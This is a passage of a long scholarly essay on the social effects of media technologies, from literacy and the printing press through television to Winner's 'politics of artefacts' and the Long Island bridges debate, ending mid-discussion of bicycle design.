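Scribner and Cole concluded that people improve at what they do with a script and at closely related tasks. On every task, some people who couldn't read did as well as the readers. This is strong evidence against the idea that reading by itself produces abstract thought. Literacy could still have narrower effects, such as improving people's ability to give clear instructions, which is useful to anyone.

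The Vai readers had chosen to learn the script, and clear speakers may have been more likely to do so. If so, the letter-writers might have explained the game well even without learning to write. But this kind of self-selection would make the negative results more convincing, because if cleverer men tended to learn the script, they should have done better at sorting and reasoning too, and they didn't.

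The study can't settle Goody's claim about whole societies, because the Vai had no libraries and few long texts. A farmer with a pile of letters can't compare centuries of conflicting books. Scribner and Cole accepted that the effects of writing over history are a separate question, and expected broader skills where people used writing for more purposes. Defending Goody's thesis this way means attributing much of the effect to libraries, schools and habits of argument. Anthropologists largely moved in that direction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they turned in the 1980s from comparing oral and literate societies to studying how particular groups read and write.

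### Eisenstein's printing revolution

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein read McLuhan on Gutenberg and agreed that the printing press had mattered enormously, but she complained that historians said so without explaining how. *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (Eisenstein, 1979) lists six features of print culture, and her argument rests mostly on three of them.

One effect of printing was the wide dissemination of books. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, estimates that Europe produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million in the following century. A scholar who had once travelled to see a single manuscript could now own several books and compare them at his desk. Eisenstein gives the example of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who at sixteen checked two sets of printed tables against the sky and found that both gave the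 wrong date for a meeting of Jupiter and Saturn.

Standardisation meant that readers in different towns had the same map, diagram or page, so they could write to each other about it and send the publisher corrections.

Fixity depends on how errors spread. A scribe copies existing mistakes and adds a few of his own, so a text tends to get worse with each copying. A printer repeats the same mistake in a thousand copies, which makes it easy to find. The University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* describes the "Wicked Bible" of 1631, whose printers left a "not" out of the commandment on adultery. A printer can correct such a mistake in the next edition, so scholars can build on a text rather than struggle to recover it. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Typographical fixity*, Eisenstein calls fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement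 of learning".

Eisenstein's argument about print is Goody's argument about comparing written accounts, with far more accounts and far more people comparing them. She thought that print changed the character of the Renaissance and helped cause the Reformation and modern science. Critics called her a determinist, although she had described printing as "an agent, not the agent" of change, a phrase recorded in Trettien's notes, *Eisenstein 1983*. She also saw where her evidence was thin. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, the shorter version of her book, she says that showing that printing led to standardisation is different from showing how standardisation affected laws, languages or minds.

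### Johns's reply

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns argued that fixity doesn't come from the press. Seventeenth-century readers had good reason to distrust printed books. Rival publishers quickly pirated Galileo's book on the moon and copied its pictures badly. The first collected edition of Shakespeare had erratic spelling and wrong page numbers, and no two copies were identical. Tycho avoided these problems because he ran his own press and controlled every step from writing to distribution, as few other authors could.

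In Johns's account, people had to make print trustworthy. He describes how they did it in a passage reproduced in kfitz's *the royal society and the profession of knowledge*. Writers banded together, and a group such as the Royal Society, London's scientific academy, could license books itself to mark them as reliable. They invented the learned journal, whose rules limited what printers and booksellers could do to a text. They also tried to control how people read. According to Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book*, Johns accuses Eisenstein of confusing cause and effect.

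Eisenstein and Johns debated in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and Williams (2004) reviews the exchange in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*. Eisenstein accused Johns of jumping over centuries and of blurring the spread of printing shops in the 1400s with the industrial presses of four hundred years later. Johns replied that he too considered the start of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history. He said he wanted to supplement her book, but he also thought that nobody could easily fix its faults from within her approach.

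Eisenstein and Johns were partly answering different questions, since she compared printed books with manuscripts and he compared them with what modern readers expect of a book. Six hundred slightly different printed copies of Shakespeare are a poor standard text, but copies made by six hundred scribes would have differed more. Johns is right that printing didn't prevent piracy and that readers needed a way to tell good editions from bad. But journals and licences would have done little to keep a text stable if scribes had still been copying every issue by hand.

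The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass thinks the printing revolution had even stronger effects than Eisenstein proposed, and he defends it with an argument she hardly used, that print created a great deal of handwriting. Some of the first things Gutenberg printed were indulgences, certificates of forgiveness sold by the Church, with blanks for writing in the buyer's name and the date. Printed forms like these changed how clerks worked, whether or not they were reliable texts in Eisenstein's sense.

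### Presses and growing cities

Eisenstein and Johns argued about Europe as a whole, so they had nothing to compare it with. Economists have instead compared hundreds of European cities, some of which had a press by 1500 and some of which didn't. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counted 205 early printing cities and tested whether they then grew faster than the others. He measured growth by population because income figures aren't available for most cities of the time. Deaths outnumbered births in towns then, so cities grew by attracting migrants.

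Cities with and without presses had grown at similar rates in the century before 1500. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with presses grew about 20 percentage points more than those without, after Dittmar controlled for size, universities, ports, rivers and other factors. But printers chose where to go, and they may have picked towns that were likely to grow anyway.

To get around this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Casting good type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, which a small circle of mostly German printers kept semi-secret. No one is known to have published instructions until 1540. Printers spread out from Mainz, so nearby towns were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Economists call a variable used like this an instrument.

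With controls in place, Dittmar finds that each doubling of the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having an early press by about four percentage points and its growth over the next century by about 2 per cent. If distance affected growth only through the press, dividing 2 per cent by 0.04 gives the effect of a press on growth, about 50 per cent. Using unrounded numbers and measuring growth in logarithms, Dittmar estimates the effect at 78 percentage points. From his two estimates he concludes that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in that century.

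That is a wide range, and the upper figure is uncertain. Its standard error is half the estimate, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's size. The method also assumes that being near Mainz didn't help towns after 1500 in some other way. Dittmar tested this by using distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg instead, and none predicted growth in the same way. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out some other influence peculiar to the middle Rhine. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of towns without presses, in which case Europe as a whole gained less. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, found no sign that the press affected overall productivity.

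Dittmar's most useful evidence on what a medium does by itself comes from comparing ports with inland cities. Among ports, the advantage of having a press was about a fourfold difference in size over the century, though he had only 16 ports with presses and 29 without. Among inland cities, the advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Dittmar thinks the reason is that printers taught merchants to calculate. From the 1480s they produced hundreds of handbooks on interest, exchange rates and bookkeeping. These helped most where cheap water transport let merchants make large deals. The benefits stayed local because books were heavy and easily spoiled by damp. Carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days.

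### Presses and the Reformation

Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, used the same instrument to test whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant. There is a good historical case for a link. Martin Luther posted his theses in 1517, and by 1520 his thirty publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers wrote short pamphlets, often about eight pages long, that a literate person could read aloud to others. Because transport was expensive and there was no copyright, these works spread mainly through reprinting in other towns.

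In the raw figures, cities with presses were actually somewhat less likely to become Protestant. But printers favored big cities and cathedral cities, where the Church was strong and a major customer. Jared Rubin therefore controlled for size, bishops, universities, trade and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, and then brought in distance from Mainz. The table gives his estimates of how many percentage points a press added to a city's chance of being Protestant.

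| Year | With controls only | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

In the published version, Rubin (2014) reports an effect of at least 29 percentage points by 1600. The decline over time makes sense if the press mattered most while the message was new, and princes and armies mattered more later.

The gap between the columns calls for caution. Rubin attributes it to towns with more literate clergy, which he says attracted printers but resisted Luther, hiding the effect of the press in the simpler analysis. This is plausible, but he has no direct measure of literacy before printing. When he used a different statistical model for the last stage, the 1600 estimate turned slightly negative and was no longer significant. His method also drops any country where every city made the same choice, so the results come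 mainly from the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of German and neighbouring states. Italy, which stayed Catholic, had 56 early printing cities in Dittmar's count, more than Germany.

A press seems to have helped reformers in cities that could choose whether to adopt the Reformation. How competitive the printing trade was also mattered. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities up to 1600. When an owner died young, his firm printed much less, but new printers moved in and the city's trade became more competitive for a long time. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, a column republished on Naked Capitalism in 2015, argues that competition and openness in the media were crucial to the Reformation, and may matter most where political freedom is most limited.

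### Metal type in Korea and Istanbul

All this evidence comes from Europe, and Rubin notes that people in the East had known printing for centuries before Gutenberg. Chinese printers were carving whole pages on wooden blocks by the ninth century, and in the 1040s the artisan Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Korean monks printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377. Nothing like the Reformation followed in either country.

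Differences in technique are part of the explanation. A European printer needed only a few hundred kinds of type, while a Chinese printer needed thousands, so carving a block was usually cheaper. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China from the 1580s, observed that a carver could cut a page about as fast as a European could set one. A Chinese printer could store the block and print copies as buyers appeared. A European printer had to break up his type to reuse it, so he printed a whole edition at once and then had to sell it. Type therefore encouraged printers to publish a stream of new titles, such as pamphlets against the pope, while blocks made it easier to keep an old text available.

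This difference in preferred use is only a partial explanation. Sixteenth-century Chinese publishers also sold large numbers of novels, almanacs and guides to the civil service examinations. The guides helped candidates master the Confucian texts that the state prescribed, so cheap print probably strengthened official doctrine there.

Korea is a harder case for anyone who credits the alphabet or the press with changing society. In the 1440s King Sejong introduced an alphabet, now called Hangul, and his printers soon cast metal type for it. Korea had both inventions before Gutenberg printed his Bible. But the court owned the type and printed mostly in small runs for officials, who went on writing in Chinese. Scholars at court had protested against the alphabet in 1444. Korea had hardly any printers who depended on sales, and few powerful readers wanted what such printers might have sold.

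In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. No one in the city printed Turkish in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika got the sultan's permission in 1727, and he had to leave out religious works. Historians long blamed the delay on a ban by earlier sultans. Kathryn Schwartz re-examined the evidence in 2017 and found that the claim rested largely on European travellers' tales.

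Rubin and the economists Metin Coşgel and Thomas Miceli have argued that sultans held back printing, while adopting guns without delay, because they relied on religious scholars to justify their rule and cheap books would have weakened those scholars. Others point to a large profession of copyists and to readers who preferred handwritten books. These explanations differ on who was reluctant, but all of them have to account for why printers in Istanbul used presses for more than two hundred years in every major written language of the city except those of its rulers.

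## Television: measuring a medium as it arrived

Dittmar and Rubin had to estimate the effects of the printing press from old city records. Television spread within a single generation, in countries that already held regular elections, tested schoolchildren and surveyed households, so researchers could compare how people behaved with and without it. Most of the careful measurement came after 2000, when three writers had already given very different accounts of what the medium does.

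### Three accounts

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams wrote *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974) partly against McLuhan. He rejected the idea that inventors stumble on a machine that then remakes society. In his account, armies, governments and trading companies had wanted faster long-distance communication for decades, and they drove the work on telegraphy and radio that led to television. Home sets then suited people who had moved away for work and lived in small private houses but still needed news from outside. Broadcasting was also a choice. People first used radio to send messages between stations, but manufacturers wanted to sell sets and needed programmes to make them worth buying.

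Williams's main complaint about McLuhan was political. If a medium has the same effects whoever controls it, there is no point in arguing about whether a government, an advertiser or a public corporation should run the station, and nobody is responsible for the results. Williams thought technology had some power, but only to set limits and exert pressures. On his account, television should affect people differently under different owners. In 1973 he counted a week's programmes on five British and Californian channels and found that the commercial ones gave more time to films and drama series, and the public ones more to news and education. He didn't measure whether this affected viewers.

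Neil Postman, who taught at New York University, was much closer to McLuhan. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) he contrasted television with an America that got its politics from print and long speeches. In Peoria in 1854, Stephen Douglas spoke for three hours, and Abraham Lincoln then sent the audience home for dinner because his reply would take about as long. Postman argued that television has to keep people watching, so it turns every subject, including war, religion and elections, into entertainment. He thought it did most harm when it tried to be serious, and he wasn't worried about game shows because nobody takes them seriously. If he is right, viewers of television news should end up badly informed, and better news programmes shouldn't help much.

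Joshua Meyrowitz, an American communications scholar, combined McLuhan's ideas with those of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had compared social life to a theatre. A waiter can be polite to customers in the dining room and rude about them in the kitchen only while they can't see into the kitchen. In *No Sense of Place* (1985), Meyrowitz argued that print had similarly kept groups apart. A five-year-old can't read a book on what parents should hide from their children, but can hear a television warning that the next programme is unsuitable for children. Meyrowitz thought that television let children see how adults behave among themselves, let men and women see each other's private conduct, and showed voters their leaders up close. He predicted that, largely regardless of what was on, these groups would become more alike and people would defer less to authority.

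### Where the hours came from

Somebody who starts watching two hours of television a day has to give up two hours of something else. Researchers call this displacement. Schramm's study, whose results McLuhan had dismissed, showed it early on. In 1959 his team surveyed children in two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) reports that first-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and forty minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 13 fewer sleeping, and 20 fewer reading and watching films. These reductions total 101 minutes, almost exactly the time they spent watching television.

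Television replaced more than similar pastimes. A survey of 622 children in Boston in 1950 and 1951 matched those with and without a set by age, sex and social class. The children with television spent about an hour and a half longer each day on all media combined, went to bed almost half an hour later, and did less homework and active play.

The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams ran the most famous study of television's arrival. By 1973, television was the most popular leisure activity in North America, according to McMillen's *The Town Without Television*, but one small town in British Columbia still had no reception because it lay in a valley that the signal didn't reach. Williams's team called it Notel. They tested its residents just before television came and again two years later, and did the same in two similar towns nearby, Unitel, which had one channel, and Multitel, which had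 several.

*The Impact of Television* (1986), which Williams edited, reports several changes for the worse. People in Notel had gone to more dances, suppers and sports events than people in the other towns, but they went to fewer after television arrived. The town's children had scored higher on tests of creative thinking, but they lost that lead within two years. Observers in the school playgrounds recorded an increase in hitting and pushing in Notel and little change in the other two towns. The psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall later put the rise in physical aggression at 160 per cent.

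These results fit displacement, at least for the dances and suppers, but they come from a single town. The playground figures rest on 45 children across all three places, and any other change in Notel between 1973 and 1975 would look like an effect of television. The study has carried a great deal of weight anyway. When the political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television had emptied America's clubs and associations, this was the only evidence of cause and effect that he relied on, according to Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*

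Benjamin Olken tested Putnam's idea in more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Because mountains block the signal in some places, neighbouring villages receive different numbers of television channels. Each extra channel was associated with about seven more minutes of television a day. People there also listened to about seven more minutes of radio, because places that receive one signal well tend to receive the other well. Olken couldn't separate the effects of the two, so his results apply to television and radio together.

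The average village in the survey had 179 groups, from Koran study circles to school committees. With each extra channel, a village had about 7 per cent fewer groups, and adults went to about 11 per cent fewer meetings. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work on public facilities declined the most, while religious groups showed no clear change. People didn't visit their friends more to make up for it. Savings clubs, in which members pay into a pot and take turns to receive it, fell by about 14 per cent. The loss of a club is an imposed transformation, because a woman who never watches television can't save with her neighbours if they have stopped meeting.

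Displacement can't be the whole explanation. Fourteen extra minutes a day come to 21 hours over three months, but villagers reported going to only about one meeting fewer, so most of the time must have come from other activities. Trust also fell. About a quarter of the villagers said that people in general can be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by nearly four percentage points. Olken concluded that broadcasting had changed attitudes as well as how people spent their time, though he couldn't say whether this came from the programmes or from seeing less of the neighbours.

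### Fewer voters

American adults used other media less once television arrived. Radio listening fell from four hours a day per household in 1950 to just over two in 1955. Gentzkow found that newspaper circulation also fell in states that got television before the licensing freeze ended, relative to states that got it later. In a national survey during the 1952 election, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio.

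Viewers got less political news from television than from newspapers. Until 1963 the evening news on CBS and NBC lasted fifteen minutes, and the text of a 1950s newscast would fill three columns of a newspaper's front page. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour of news, including twenty minutes of sport and weather. A congressman's local newspaper covered his race at length, but a television station whose signal crossed several districts had little time for any one of them. In the 1952 survey, voters in counties with television were 34 percentage points less likely to name a candidate when asked whom they had just voted for in the House of Representatives. Gentzkow warns that the survey covers only one year, so he couldn't compare each county with itself before television.

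Gentzkow could measure television's effect on voter turnout by comparing rural counties that got it early with those that didn't. Signals carried about a hundred miles, so Newton County, Indiana, got television early from Chicago despite having 27 people per square mile and no urban population. Other rural counties were too far from any big city. He divided the counties into eighteen overlapping groups by characteristics such as size, income and education. Turnout fell with television in every group, and the fall was statistically significant in all but one.

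Television lowered turnout most in midterm elections, by about two percentage points per decade. In presidential years the estimated effect was about a third as large and could have been zero. Gentzkow estimates that by 1970 television had cut midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, half of the decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable versions of his model give estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he asks readers to treat the size of the effect with great caution.

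Postman's account also predicts badly informed voters, but the cause here is simpler than the one he gave. People moved from media that carried a lot of local politics to one that carried very little, so they would have known less about their congressman even if television news had been entirely serious. Gentzkow cites supporting evidence from a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh. Residents who still had television but had lost their local paper knew less about the House race than similar people in a nearby county, but just as much about the presidential race.

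### Feared effects that did not appear

Most American paediatricians in the early 2000s believed that television harmed the brain development of children under five. Studies had often found that heavy viewers later did worse at school. Gentzkow and Shapiro show how easily such comparisons go wrong. Using data on American pupils from 1965, they found that watching more television was associated with higher test scores when they controlled for family background but not wealth, and with lower scores when they controlled for wealth but not family background.

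Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) used the timing of television's arrival to estimate its effect on test scores. Their data came from the Coleman Study, a government survey that tested hundreds of thousands of pupils. The pupils in grades six, nine and twelve had been born between 1948 and 1954. In a town that got television in 1954, the sixth-graders had grown up with it, while the twelfth-graders had started school without it. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the gap between the two grades' scores in such towns with the gap in towns where both grades had grown up with television. They estimate that each extra year of television before school raised scores in adolescence by 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny amount. They can rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year.

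Television's effect differed between children, as displacement would lead one to expect. In their 2007 draft, Gentzkow and Shapiro used each child's background to predict how often the parents had read aloud. For children near the bottom of that scale, a year of television raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations, although this estimate is only marginally significant. For children near the top, the estimated effect was slightly negative, but the true effect could have been zero. Children who would otherwise have heard little conversation gained vocabulary from *I Love Lucy*, while those whose mothers would have read to them may have lost a little. These results cover only preschool viewing in the 1950s and its long-term effects, so they don't contradict the finding that Notel's schoolchildren hit each other more.

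Olken also tested whether villages with fewer clubs were worse governed, as Putnam's earlier work on Italy had led many people to expect. All his villages were building a road with public money and had to account for it at open meetings. Attendance fell by about 3 per cent with each extra channel, but as many people spoke, and they were just as likely to raise suspicions of corruption. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each had actually cost. Villages with more channels had no more money missing, and on most of his measures they had less. The people who stayed at home may have been those who would not have spoken at the meetings anyway.

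### When the programmes did the work

The Brazilian network Globo reached different parts of the country at different times from 1965 onwards. Most Brazilians watched its evening soap operas, called *novelas*, in which families were far smaller than real ones. In 1970 a Brazilian woman could expect to have nearly six children. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72 per cent of the main female characters aged fifty or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

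La Ferrara and her colleagues found that women had fewer children after Globo reached their area, with no decline linked to Globo in the ten years before. Among women aged 25 to 34, the chance of giving birth in a given year was 8 per cent below the average for their age, and among those aged 35 to 44 it was 11 per cent below. There was no clear effect on younger women, so Globo's viewers seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. The overall effect was about the same as that of two more years of schooling, and was largest among poorer women.

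Displacement could explain some of this, since couples who watch television in the evening aren't doing other things. But it can't explain why parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name a baby after a leading character in that year's *novelas*. Births also fell more after a *novela* about people rising in the world, and among women close in age to its heroine. A rival network, SBT, which relied on shows from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births. That comparison is slightly unfair, because SBT began only in 1981, when much of its audience already had Globo, so the names are better evidence. In the version published four years later, La Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the *novelas*, and not just television, affected people's choices.

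Raymond Williams's account fits the start of this story. Brazil's military government wanted to bind the country together and control political news, so it subsidised credit for television sets and favoured Globo. It gave station licences to political allies. This helps the researchers, because politicians had no reason to hand out licences according to local birth rates. But the government also wanted to populate its remote borders and had no interest in family planning. Some of the writers Globo hired were in trouble with the regime, and they used the *novelas* to promote women's independence. The network's backers got the united audience they wanted, but the network also changed family life in ways they hadn't sought.

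Meyrowitz could cite the Brazilian result as support, since poor women were watching how richer families lived at home. He could also cite *The Power of TV* (2009), by the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, which surveyed 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable between 2001 and 2003. Women in the newly connected villages became less accepting of wife-beating and reported more say in their households. In Notel, however, children's ideas about what boys and girls should do became more traditional after television came. If seeing into other people's homes were enough to blur the differences between the sexes, the same change should have happened in Canada. A better explanation is that North American programmes of the 1970s and Indian ones of 2002 showed women doing different things.

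Italy offers a cleaner test of the effect of content, because its viewers already had public television. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, which showed only entertainment, reached some places before others. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that Berlusconi's party won more support among people with early access to it, both in his first election, in 1994, and in the four that followed. The effect came from the very young and the old, who watched the most. Those who had watched as children were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on measures of cognitive skill. Durante and his colleagues argue that this made them more open to Berlusconi's populism.

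The Italian result supports a different claim from Postman's, though it looks like the strongest evidence he has. He blamed television as such, but the Italians who did better on these measures also had television, with fewer years of Mediaset. The apparent conflict with the American test scores can be explained by what children would otherwise have done. Early American television replaced radio, play and some sleep, while Mediaset probably took part of its audience from public channels that carried more news and education.

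News can change votes in a more obvious way. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns whose companies had not. The channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. These towns already had television, so the study measured the effect of a new channel.

### One medium, two kinds of news

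Canada came closest to an experiment that varies the content and keeps the medium fixed. When television began there in 1952, the government allowed only one station in each area so that the network would spread quickly across a huge country. Until 1958, some areas therefore had only a station run by the public broadcaster, the CBC, and others had only a private one. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) compared the two kinds of area in elections from 1935 to 1958.

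Public and private stations carried almost the same share of entertainment. Their news differed because the CBC made its programmes in a few big cities for the whole nation, while private stations filled their schedules with local news, which was cheap to produce and helped to pay for American shows. For every hour of national news and information in the evening, private stations broadcast about 40 minutes of local material and public stations about 18.

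Overall, television lowered turnout by two to three percentage points, much as Gentzkow's work would suggest, but the fall occurred only in districts with public stations. In districts with private stations, turnout didn't change, and members of parliament mentioned places in their districts more often in debates and voted against their party more often, as one would expect if constituents were watching. Polarisation, which many people now blame on television, fell slightly in both kinds of district.

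The two groups of places differed from the start, since the CBC took Montreal and Toronto first. Bühler and Dickens adjust for this by simulating where and when stations might have opened, and the result holds. In a second check, which uses hills and mountains much as Olken did, the gap between public and private districts is about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

Daily newspaper circulation per person fell at about the same rate after television arrived in cities with public stations and in cities with private ones. The medium by itself therefore displaced newspapers, whichever type of station people had, but this reduced voter turnout only where television didn't replace the local news that people had stopped reading. The difference in turnout counts against McLuhan's claim that content hardly matters, and against Postman's expectation that television news would leave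 people no better able to take part in politics.

The Canadian case also suggests that television has no fixed bias towards national news. Gentzkow explains the lack of local politics on American television partly by cost, because a broadcaster saves far more than a newspaper does by giving everyone the same programme. But private Canadian stations used the same technology and found local news cheaper to make, because they operated under a different licensing policy and had a different source of income.

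Some of television's effect seems to come from the medium itself. Gentzkow contrasts it with radio, which raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. He suggests that one reason for the difference is that people can read a newspaper while listening to the radio but not while watching television. But how long people watch also depends on what is showing. In Java, extra channels did not change how many households owned a set, but they led people to watch for longer.

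## How objects steer their users: politics, scripts and affordances

The Canadian results suggest that a medium's effects depend partly on who runs it and how they make money. Since about 1980, scholars have had a similar argument about smaller things, such as bridges, bicycles, doors and hotel keys. They disagree about how much of an object's influence comes from its physical form and how much from the people who design it, own it or make rules about it. Small objects help with this question because an observer can usually see exactly what the form does.

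### Two claims about machines and power

Langdon Winner, who told the story of the driver shouting to his neighbour, gave the best-known statement of this argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. He made two claims, which readers often treat as one.

His first claim was that a design can settle a dispute in someone's favour. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who made harvesting machines in Chicago, was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. He spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines that unskilled men could operate. The castings were worse and cost more, and the company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone. The purchase is hard to explain as an attempt to save money.

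Winner's example of the tomato harvester is harder for a defender of the neutral-tool view to dismiss than McCormick's machines, because nobody seems to have wanted the result, whereas McCormick wanted to break a union and used the machines to do it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in a single pass, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 meant that only large growers could afford one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although output rose. By the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had gone.

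Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner argues that public universities had worked on big farms' problems for decades, so their successes tended to help big farms. Small growers who never used a harvester still had to compete with those who owned one, which makes this an imposed transformation. However, the figures can't show how much of this change the machine caused. In 1964 the United States ended the programme that had brought Mexican labourers to these farms, which gave growers another strong reason to mechanise.

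Winner also claimed that some technologies require, or at least suit, a certain form of authority, whatever their designers want. Friedrich Engels had said something like this in 1872, when he told anarchists that even after a revolution a cotton mill would need workers to keep to its timetable. Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command whether the country that has it is a democracy or a dictatorship. Solar power is a weaker case, because its advocates say that it suits local control but not that it requires it.

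Most technologies fall somewhere between the bomb and the solar panel, and it is hard to tell whether the way people are organised around them is necessary or just habit. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that railways had needed hierarchies of salaried managers, because family firms couldn't coordinate trains over such distances. Winner mentions Swedish car workers organised in teams and worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia as possible counterexamples, but leaves the question open. He also concedes that context matters, since the ship that Plato thought needed one captain and an obedient crew needs only a caretaker when it is tied up at the dock.

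Winner feared that if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, governments would have to protect it from thieves with informers, wiretaps and perhaps martial law. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since the 1980s. It vets the workers and guards the plants with specially trained gendarmes, but it still holds free elections. Plutonium seems to require a good deal of policing, though in France this has mostly stayed around the plants.

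### The bridges of Long Island

The example that made Winner's article famous fills only three paragraphs, according to the historian of technology James Sumner in a mailing-list discussion to which Berry (2015) also contributed. From the 1920s Robert Moses built parks, roads and bridges across New York, including some two hundred low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner's explanation, taken from Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), was that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, away from his new park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

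The German sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined the evidence in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found that Caro's claim about the bridges rested on two interviews, both given decades after the event. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said he had received the order. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said he had noticed the low bridges while driving, bought a yardstick and measured one at eleven feet. Joerges also learned that parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries anyway, under a rule that went back to nineteenth-century park drives for light carriages. Long Island had a railway, and buses could reach the beach on ordinary roads. In the same issue of the journal, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a bus timetable for the route. Berry recalls that they had discussed publishing it alone, as the shortest definitive refutation ever.

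The cost of travel probably kept more people away than the bridges did. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses complained that the 80-cent one-way fare sent low-income families to Coney Island instead. For a family of four paying full fare, the round trip to Jones Beach cost $6.40, more than eight hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of 75 cents. The same family could take the subway to Coney Island and back for 80 cents, at ten cents a ride.

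After 1999, Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, measured the 20 original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he found Moses's clearances substantially lower and decided that Shapiro had been right. In Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, he said they were usually a foot or more lower. The historian Kenneth Jackson still disagrees, and says the designer in charge of the bridges attributed their height to cost.

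Campanella's measurements weaken part of Joerges's case. If the other parkways also banned buses but had higher bridges, the ban can't explain the difference in height. Cost or Moses's intentions might. Shapiro told Caro that Moses knew a later politician could change a law but would find it much harder to change a bridge, which would explain why he wanted low bridges as well as a ban.

Joerges also had a more general objection, which he thought mattered more than the debunking. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) looks for the power of things in the words of those who speak for them, such as officials and owners, and doubts that it lies in their physical form. This goes too far, because a twelve-foot bus would not fit under a nine-foot arch even if New York repealed the parkway rule. But he is right that the arch stops a rich tourist's coach as surely as a city bus. It works against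 poor people only while they take the bus and richer people drive.

*The Public Thing*, an article on the politics of artefacts, accepts Joerges's correction but keeps the lesson that objects can have political consequences, intended or not. The Moses story is poor evidence even for that, since buses reached the beach. A less remembered passage in Winner's article gives better evidence. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements kept them out of public life, mostly because nobody had thought about their needs.

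Joerges compared the retellings of the bridge story to Chinese whispers, and Winner's own account has changed too. In a preface written forty years later, Winner places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built for general traffic. He also writes that people now look for political artefacts in algorithms and artificial intelligence.

### Who decided what a bicycle was

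Other sociologists had already moved the explanation from objects to people. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's approach, the social construction of technology, holds that social groups decide what a technology becomes and what it is for. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they applied to machines a rule from the sociology of science, that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. X-rays exist and N-rays turned out not to, but a researcher can't use that fact to explain why physicists believed in either. Similarly, a researcher can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, and has to find out which people it worked for.

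Their example is the bicycle. The usual machine of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed to its hub, so each turn of the pedals carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. That is about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across and about 2.4 metres for one half that size, so a bigger wheel was faster.

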